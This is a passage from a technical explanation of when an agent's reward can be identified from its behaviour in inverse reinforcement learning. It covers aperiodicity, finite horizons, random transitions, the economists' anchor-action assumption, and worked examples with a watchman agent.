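This fails if the environment is periodic, like the one with states S, A and B, where the observer can raise the rewards in S and lower those in A and B without changing any decision. Kim and colleagues prove that, if the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward is identifiable for some horizon exactly when the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no whole number above 1 divides the length of every loop. A horizon of $2T_0$ is long enough if the agent can be at any pair after $T_0$ steps.

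One state where the agent can stay put is enough to remove the periodicity, so Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists who want to infer a mouse's preferences to build a maze where the mouse can remain still. Layouts without such a state can also work. In an example from Cao and colleagues, state A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The loops have lengths two and three, and a horizon of seven steps suffices.

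The result can fail when transitions are random. Kim and colleagues give the example of an agent whose next state is uniformly random whatever it does. It acts at random even if one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest, so that difference can't be inferred from its behaviour. Cao and colleagues extended the result to environments with random transitions, provided the expected discounted time in each state varies enough between sequences of actions to span as many dimensions as there are states. This holds, for instance, if the environment is aperiodic and every state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state distributions as it has possible next states.

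The observer also has to know the agent's reward for ending in each state. Suppose the watchman gets no reward from his rounds but a reward of 1 for finishing at gate 2, where his car is parked. He moves at random until his last decision, when he heads for gate 2 with probability 0.731. An observer who assumes that he doesn't care where he finishes will infer a reward of 1 for moving to gate 2 and −1 for leaving it. This reward fits his behaviour at every step, because over a whole shift the rewards for moving back and forth cancel, leaving only a term that depends on where he starts and finishes. An unknown final reward therefore brings back all the ambiguity of potential shaping.

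A finite horizon also requires more data. Cao and colleagues point out that the observer must see many complete trajectories instead of a single long one, because the policy changes from step to step.

### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists often study behavior in a single environment, with one discount factor and no known final period. In that case, they assume that they know the reward for one action in every state, and usually set it to zero. Kang (2026) calls this action the anchor in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. The idea goes back to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar (2002), whose result Kang describes as the classical one on identification.

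Economists explain random choices without an entropy bonus. Their agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. Kang proves that if the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution with mean zero and unit scale, the agent has the same action values and the same policy as an entropy-regularised agent with $\lambda = 1$. An observer who sees only states and actions cannot tell the two agents apart, so the assumption economists use to identify the reward works for both.

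Let $a_0$ be the anchor. Rearranging the reward formula for this action gives

$$V(s) = R(s,a_0) - \lambda \log \pi(a_0 \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a_0)\, V(s').$$

This is the Bellman equation of an agent that always takes $a_0$, with a known reward at each step, so it has exactly one solution. The values then determine the rewards for all other actions. For the watchman, setting the reward for staying to zero gives a value of 13.13 for both states and a reward of 1 for switching, which is correct.

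The assumption that staying earns 0 in both states is wrong for the agent with the state reward (0, 1), which moves to state 2 with probability 0.711. This agent earns 1 for staying in state 2. If the observer sets that reward to 0, the formula gives a reward of 9 for switching in state 1 and −9 for switching in state 2. The agent's lasting preference for state 2 then appears as a reward for entering that state and a penalty for leaving it.

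Whether the mistake matters depends on the prediction. Rawat and Rust describe identification as a challenge shared by economists, who mainly want to predict the effects of policy changes, and machine learning researchers, who mainly want to train agents from demonstrations. The anchor is harmless for some policy changes, such as a tax that takes 1 from the agent each time it switches. The true reward and the anchored one differ only by shaping, and the tax leaves the transitions and the discount factor unchanged. Both rewards therefore give the same probabilities under the tax, 0.60 for moving from state 1 to state 2 and 0.92 for remaining in state 2.

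If the discount factor falls to 0.5, the agent will move to state 2 with probability 0.62, but the anchored reward predicts 0.99. An intervention that changes where actions lead can cause similar errors.

Assuming a known reward for one action, the anchor, is most plausible when that action has a natural reward of zero, such as leaving a market for good. The observer can't test this assumption with the same record of behavior, because the equations have a solution for any reward assigned to the anchor and any policy that gives every action a positive probability. The observer can at least use the record to test the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

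The method also magnifies errors when the agent is patient. With a discount factor of 0.9 and staying as the anchor, an error in $\log \pi(\text{stay} \mid s)$ causes an error ten times as large in $V(s)$. For the watchman, 1,000 moves leave a typical error of about 1.0 in $V(2) - V(1)$, compared with 0.31 when the observer adds 1,000 moves at a discount factor of 0.5. If the agent is a perfect optimiser, the anchor doesn't identify the reward, because the losses remain unknown.
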